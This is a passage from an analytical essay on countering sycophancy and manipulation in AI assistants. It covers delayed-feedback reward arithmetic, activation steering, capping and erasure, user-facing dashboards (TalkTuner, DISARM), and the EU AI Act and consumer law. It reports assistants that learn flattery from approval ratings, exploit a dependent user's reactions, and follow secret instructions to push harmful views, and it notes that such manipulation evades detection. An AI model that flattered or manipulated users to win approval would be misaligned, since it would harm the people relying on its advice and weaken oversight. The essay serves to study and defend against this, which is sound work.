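People sometimes approve of a reply and regret it afterwards, so a developer could ask for a second rating after the consequences are clearer. Suppose the dependent user has opened her café, and three months later she would approve of the candid reply 70 percent of the time and the validating one 40 percent. Validation now gains 35 points immediately and loses 30 later. If the later rating has weight w, validation still pays when:

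(1 − w) × 35 > w × 30

The later rating needs more than 54 percent of the weight to remove the incentive. If only one user in ten answers the follow-up and the system counts a missing answer as zero, the average later loss falls to 3 points and the required weight rises to 92 percent. Counting each answer ten times would correct this only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and they may not, because someone who lost her savings may have closed her account before the follow-up.

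The follow-up should also ask about the earlier advice, because rewarding the assistant just for her return could encourage dependence. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term rewards improve. Even her later opinion of the advice may reflect months of flattering conversation.

Using outside raters removes the incentive to exploit a particular user's reactions, and the model usually has too little information about the raters to target them instead. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, since their messages contain information about them.

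The drawback is a poorer fit to the individual, because a stranger can't know whether this user finds bluntness helpful. A compromise would be to have outside raters reject unsound advice, then use the user's reactions to choose among the remaining replies. The assistant could then learn that someone likes a gentle tone without being rewarded for leaving out the weaknesses in her plan. This would be only as reliable as the raters, and the booking experiment suggests they would miss some subtle steering.

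### Steer away from the assumption

A developer can also subtract the "seeks validation" direction from the activations during a reply, without retraining the model. The steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this would make the assistant colder towards the woman with the café plan but not much more willing to challenge her premises. Strengthening the assumption that she wants information looks more promising. In those experiments, strengthening this assumption made replies slightly less accepting of flawed premises, but also less comforting.

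That loss of comfort matters because people who imagined putting posts about personal conflicts to an AI expected reassurance or emotional support in 54 percent of cases. Someone whose mother has just died may want a few kind words as well as help with a funeral notice. Cheng and colleagues warn against pushing a model towards the same assumption in every case, such as that the user is wrong, and call for interventions that depend on context.

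One possibility is to intervene only when the assumption becomes unusually strong. Cheng and colleagues examined eight long transcripts from six people who suffered severe psychological harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to assumptions linked with sycophancy, such as that the user wanted emotional support. Llama-70B's scores fell, perhaps because it handles long conversations poorly.

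To limit such a rise, a developer could cap the activations along the direction d, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − max(0, h · d − c) d

Here c is a value that ordinary conversations rarely exceed. If c is 5, the cap lowers a conversation at 7 to 5 and leaves one at 4 unchanged. The assistant could still comfort someone after one sad message, but the cap would also affect a person whose distress was real and growing. The scores came from the models' written estimates, so the developer would have to check that the activations rise in the same way.

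### Erase the attribute

Erasing goes further by removing the activations' whole component along a direction, such as the one for dependence, but the information may survive elsewhere. If the developer edits only the last token's activations at one layer, a later layer can still attend to the activations for the user's earlier words, "I can't decide anything without you", and recover that information.

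The information can also remain in a form that a linear probe misses. Suppose two numbers in the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for dependent users and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for independent ones, with each pair equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), and logistic regression does no better than chance at separating them. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every dependent user and −1 for every independent one, and later layers could learn to combine them in a similar way. A linear probe that falls to chance is therefore poor evidence that the erasure worked. The developer should also try a nonlinear classifier and repeat the matched-user test.

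The edit may also remove something useful. If the directions for dependence and distress have a cosine similarity of 0.6, erasing dependence shrinks the distress direction to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its length. An assistant that no longer detects distress might just state the dose when someone asks about a sleeping pill after writing that she can't go on. Erasing dependence completely would also keep the assistant from encouraging someone to rely on it less, because it couldn't detect how much she relies on it.

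Developers can limit the damage by erasing the attribute only where it has no proper use, such as when the assistant judges the quality of a plan. This requires reliably separating judgement from support, but many replies contain both.

### Let users see and correct the guesses

Users could decide whether the assistant acts on its guesses about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues used their demographic probes to build an interface called TalkTuner. Beside the chat, it shows the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence for each. The user can set a guess to 100 or 0 percent, and the program then changes the model's activations to match and regenerates the reply.

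Nineteen people used the assistant and its dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, accuracy was higher for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent). Some of the dashboard's errors still explained the assistant's behaviour. For example, the assistant recommended dresses to a man while the dashboard displayed "female".

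Participants very much wanted to see the guesses (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control them (6.0), though five found the display uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half used the controls to find biased replies. One participant, who was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, changed the assistant's guess about his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day itinerary. Three found that the assistant gave more detailed answers when it took them for men.

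These participants were in effect running matched-user tests on themselves. With a control for dependence, the woman with the café plan could compare her reply with the one an independent user would get. She would learn much more from that comparison than from the label "dependent: 80 percent". But most participants were students or researchers, and someone who wants reassurance may be reluctant to look for a harsher answer.

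In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. People were more often curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to restrict who could use it, and they trusted advertisers and outside apps less than the chatbot's provider. A separate program made the inferences, so they show what a model could infer from a history, not what ChatGPT had inferred. Participants might have been less comfortable with inferences about which framings influence them.

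Other interfaces display the assistant's traits instead of the user's. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, measured six traits in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy and empathy, from the activations at the end of each user message, so the display could change before the reply appeared. In an experiment with 246 people, those with a display predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour about a third of a standard deviation better than those without one, and were less overconfident. A display that updated throughout the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

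The researchers checked the scores by instructing the model to show each trait at a level from 1 to 10. The scores tracked those levels closely, but flattery that a model learns from thumbs-up ratings might look different in its activations. A sycophancy gauge also can't show a user whether other people are getting more candid replies.

Such displays can reassure people without protecting them. In an earlier study, *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing a chatbot for emotional support saw predictions of its personality. They trusted the system more but didn't change their behaviour as the researchers had expected.

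### Flag manipulation during the conversation

A more forceful approach is to interrupt the user with warnings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative replies. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, tags under the replies name the kind of pressure, and the user can open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve.

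The researchers had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful view. About half the participants had the interface.

| After the conversation | Without the interface | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful view (0–100 scale) | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence in one's own view (0–100 scale) | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
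| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice seemed biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

A reduction of 12 points is large, and it didn't depend on people arguing about the chatbot's motives, which they did in fewer than 5 percent of their messages. In about 40 percent, they carried on without resistance.

It is less clear how much the detailed labels contributed. The comparison group received no warning, so a single notice that "this chatbot may be manipulating you" might have produced most of the effect. The study also didn't test the interface on an honest chatbot, where a false label could lead someone to reject good advice. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the labels.

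Detecting the tactics is the greater obstacle. The labels were accurate because the chatbot had to choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. When two human annotators labeled the tactics in 100 replies without seeing those choices, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). An assistant that has learned flattery from thumbs-ups makes no such plan for an interface to display. Its developer would need a working probe for susceptibility or manipulation, and would have to deal with false alarms when few users are susceptible.

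### What the law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

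Neither ban requires the developer to have intended the harm. Both cover systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, as did a 2023 draft of the first ban quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues. According to recital 29 in the Act's introduction, an intention to cause significant harm is unnecessary if the practice results in such harm.

A susceptibility model that emerged by accident could therefore lead to a violation. But the Act prohibits practices and their effects, so a system that represented susceptibility and never acted on it would violate neither ban. Extra thumbs-ups for flattery would not be enough either, because a violation requires the user to make a harmful decision. The woman who puts her savings into the café after the assistant plays down the café's weaknesses has a much better case.

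Her case might still be hard to fit under either article. Under the first, a company could argue that a habit learned from feedback is not a "purposefully" manipulative technique, although hiding the weaknesses might count as deceptive. The second doesn't use that word, but its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include emotional dependence on a chatbot, which would probably have to stem from a listed one, such as a disability. The Commission published guidance two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, but DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that it is not binding, so the courts may have to settle such questions.

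Consumer law could come closer to setting such limits. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet. The proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act for consumers, though *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves its protection in relation to AI agents as a question for further study.

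The existing directive already protects consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them. Credulity is closer to susceptibility than anything on the AI Act's list. If the new regulation keeps that protection, a company whose own audit had found that its assistant flattered dependent users could hardly claim it couldn't foresee the effect. But the rules apply to commercial practices, so they would fit an assistant that flatters someone into buying a subscription more easily than one that gives bad advice about a café.

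The proposal also relies partly on users to protect themselves. For example, it would let them switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that this kind of approach leaves too much to users. Her objection applies equally to dashboards, since the people most susceptible to flattery may be the least likely to switch it off.

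In the United States, New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. They require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in many situations, to remind people that they are talking to a machine. Those duties could help a dependent user in a crisis, but they don't address whether a chatbot may use her approval to learn which framings influence her.
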